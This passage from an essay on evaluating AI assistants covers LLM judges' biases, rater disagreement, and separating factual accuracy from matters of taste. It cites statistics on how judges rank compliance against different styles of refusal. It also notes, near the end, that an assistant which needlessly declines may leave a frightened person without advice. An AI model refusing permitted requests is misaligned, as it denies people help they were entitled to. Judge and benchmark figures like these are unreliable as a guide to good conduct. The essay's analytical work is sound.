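| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as readily when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Picking a winner is right if the raters disagreed about a drug dose, but if they disagreed about response length, it favors one group's taste. The judge's verdict doesn't show which kind of disagreement it was.

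The judge also had tastes of its own about refusals. On split pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the compliant one 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. When both answers refused, it liked refusals that offered the user something:

- A refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 per cent of the time and lost 12 per cent.
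- One that suggested some other solution won 74 per cent and lost 22 per cent.
- One that criticised the user's request won 65 per cent and lost 25 per cent.
- One that plainly stated that the assistant couldn't help won 22 per cent and lost 71 per cent.

On unclear prompts, an LLM judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked the user what they meant 6.94. An assistant that follows the rule for unclear prompts by asking first would therefore score lower.

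Training models to reason may not fix this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting how people would disagree.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. They examined the WildBench prompts that their detector, the five-category reward model, flagged as most divisive. In every dispute over whether to comply, WildBench's own judge preferred the compliant answer. Assistants that asked for clarification lost in five cases out of six.

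Removing prompts on which raters disagree would stop benchmarks from penalizing an assistant for following a reasonable policy. But a detector based on the spread of ratings doesn't identify why people disagree, so it would also remove questions on which many people believe something false, which are among the most useful tests of an assistant. A benchmark would lose less if it kept the prompt, checked the facts in each answer, and dropped only the verdict on style. For disputes over refusals, it could test whether an assistant follows its developer's published policy.

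### Whether people can judge one component at a time

All these rules assume that somebody can judge correctness without being influenced by layout, and there are good reasons to doubt that. *LLM Judges as Raters (2026)* lists the halo effect among the long-established problems with human essay marking. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)*, people tended to find longer answers more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings more helpful. An answer's information density had almost no connection with how factual they found it. The links with length and formatting were weak, and some of the effect may be good judgement, since longer answers often are more informative.

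Some evidence suggests that people can separate the components. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, showed seven people 21 pairs of answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. The seven agreed 57.6 per cent of the time on which answer was better, but 92.8 per cent of the time on which had more of a named quality. But the researchers picked the cases and the qualities, and people who share a halo effect would also agree on which answer had more of a quality.

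When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5 per cent of the time, but agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time.

The solution is to check correctness where possible instead of asking raters to judge it. In Yu and colleagues' system, a language model copies the relevant value from an answer without seeing the correct value, and an ordinary program then compares the two values. For Colin's answer, the model would copy "eight grams", and the program would compare that with the correct value, four grams. A friendly tone couldn't change the result. Raters would then judge only taste, by comparing versions that make the same claims.

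A program can look up a dose, but not whether "she will come round if you leave her alone". So the objection holds for forms that ask one reader to fill in five scores, and for advice that nobody can check in time. It is weaker against using a different method for each component.

### Whether users should set the price of accuracy

Even people who agree about every component may weigh them differently. Nineteen of Cao and colleagues' LLM judges compared two home workout plans and split 8 to 11. All of them rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. They differed in which quality they gave more weight to. Similarly, someone reading on a train may prefer a rough two-line answer to a precise twenty-line one, and that preference doesn't seem mistaken.

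This is right about trade-offs the user can see. Ruth can ask for the gist and accept that it will leave things out. But Colin didn't choose friendliness over accuracy when he approved of eight grams, because he didn't know he was giving up accuracy. The user should therefore set the weights among answers that pass the minimum, and can lower the minimum openly, for example by asking for a quick guess that the assistant labels as one.

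Where to set the minimum is still a value judgement. A wrong date in a pub quiz answer loses a point, but a wrong dose can cause liver failure, so a single minimum for all questions would be too strict for the quiz or too lax for the dose.

Developers could also learn the weights from users' choices. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on 87 qualities fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's own verdicts. Agreement with the dataset's verdicts rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. With 256 labels per dataset, this method beat retraining the judge, but with 32 it improved only two of the four judges. Most users will never supply 256 labels, so asking them directly takes less effort.

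Weights learned from Colin's votes would also be misleading about correctness. He often misses errors, so the fitted weights would make it look as if he doesn't care about them. Developers can use his choices to set the weights for taste, but not the minimum for accuracy.

### Who decides what counts as taste

Developers can find it convenient to call something taste, because they no longer have to check it, or substance, because they can then overrule the user. For example, a company might treat a slanted account of a political dispute as a matter of tone, or treat its own house style as a standard of quality.

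Training on a single vote leaves the decision to whichever raters the developer hired. *Whose Gold?* found that three LLM judges all agreed more with MultiPref's crowd workers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's reported agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the company hired. The choice of raters didn't change the ranking of MultiPref's six models, but *Whose Gold?* estimates that it would almost certainly change at least one model's rank on a leaderboard of twenty.

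If each component has a written rule, people can at least dispute that rule. Röttger and colleagues make this case for detailed guidelines, which outsiders can read and challenge. They also warn that the process can ignore minority views if the people who hold them have no part in it. Publishing each rater's verdicts alongside the rules would let critics sort the components differently and see how the results change.

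When people can't agree whether a component is a matter of taste or substance, the developer can compare the harm from each possible mistake. Treating taste as substance gives somebody a style they dislike, while treating substance as taste may lead somebody to take a dangerous dose of a drug. That is a reason to check the answer for accuracy whenever an error could injure someone, and to leave the choice to the user when the worst result is irritation. The comparison doesn't settle refusals, where both mistakes can be serious. An assistant that answers may help someone do harm, and one that declines may leave a frightened person without advice.
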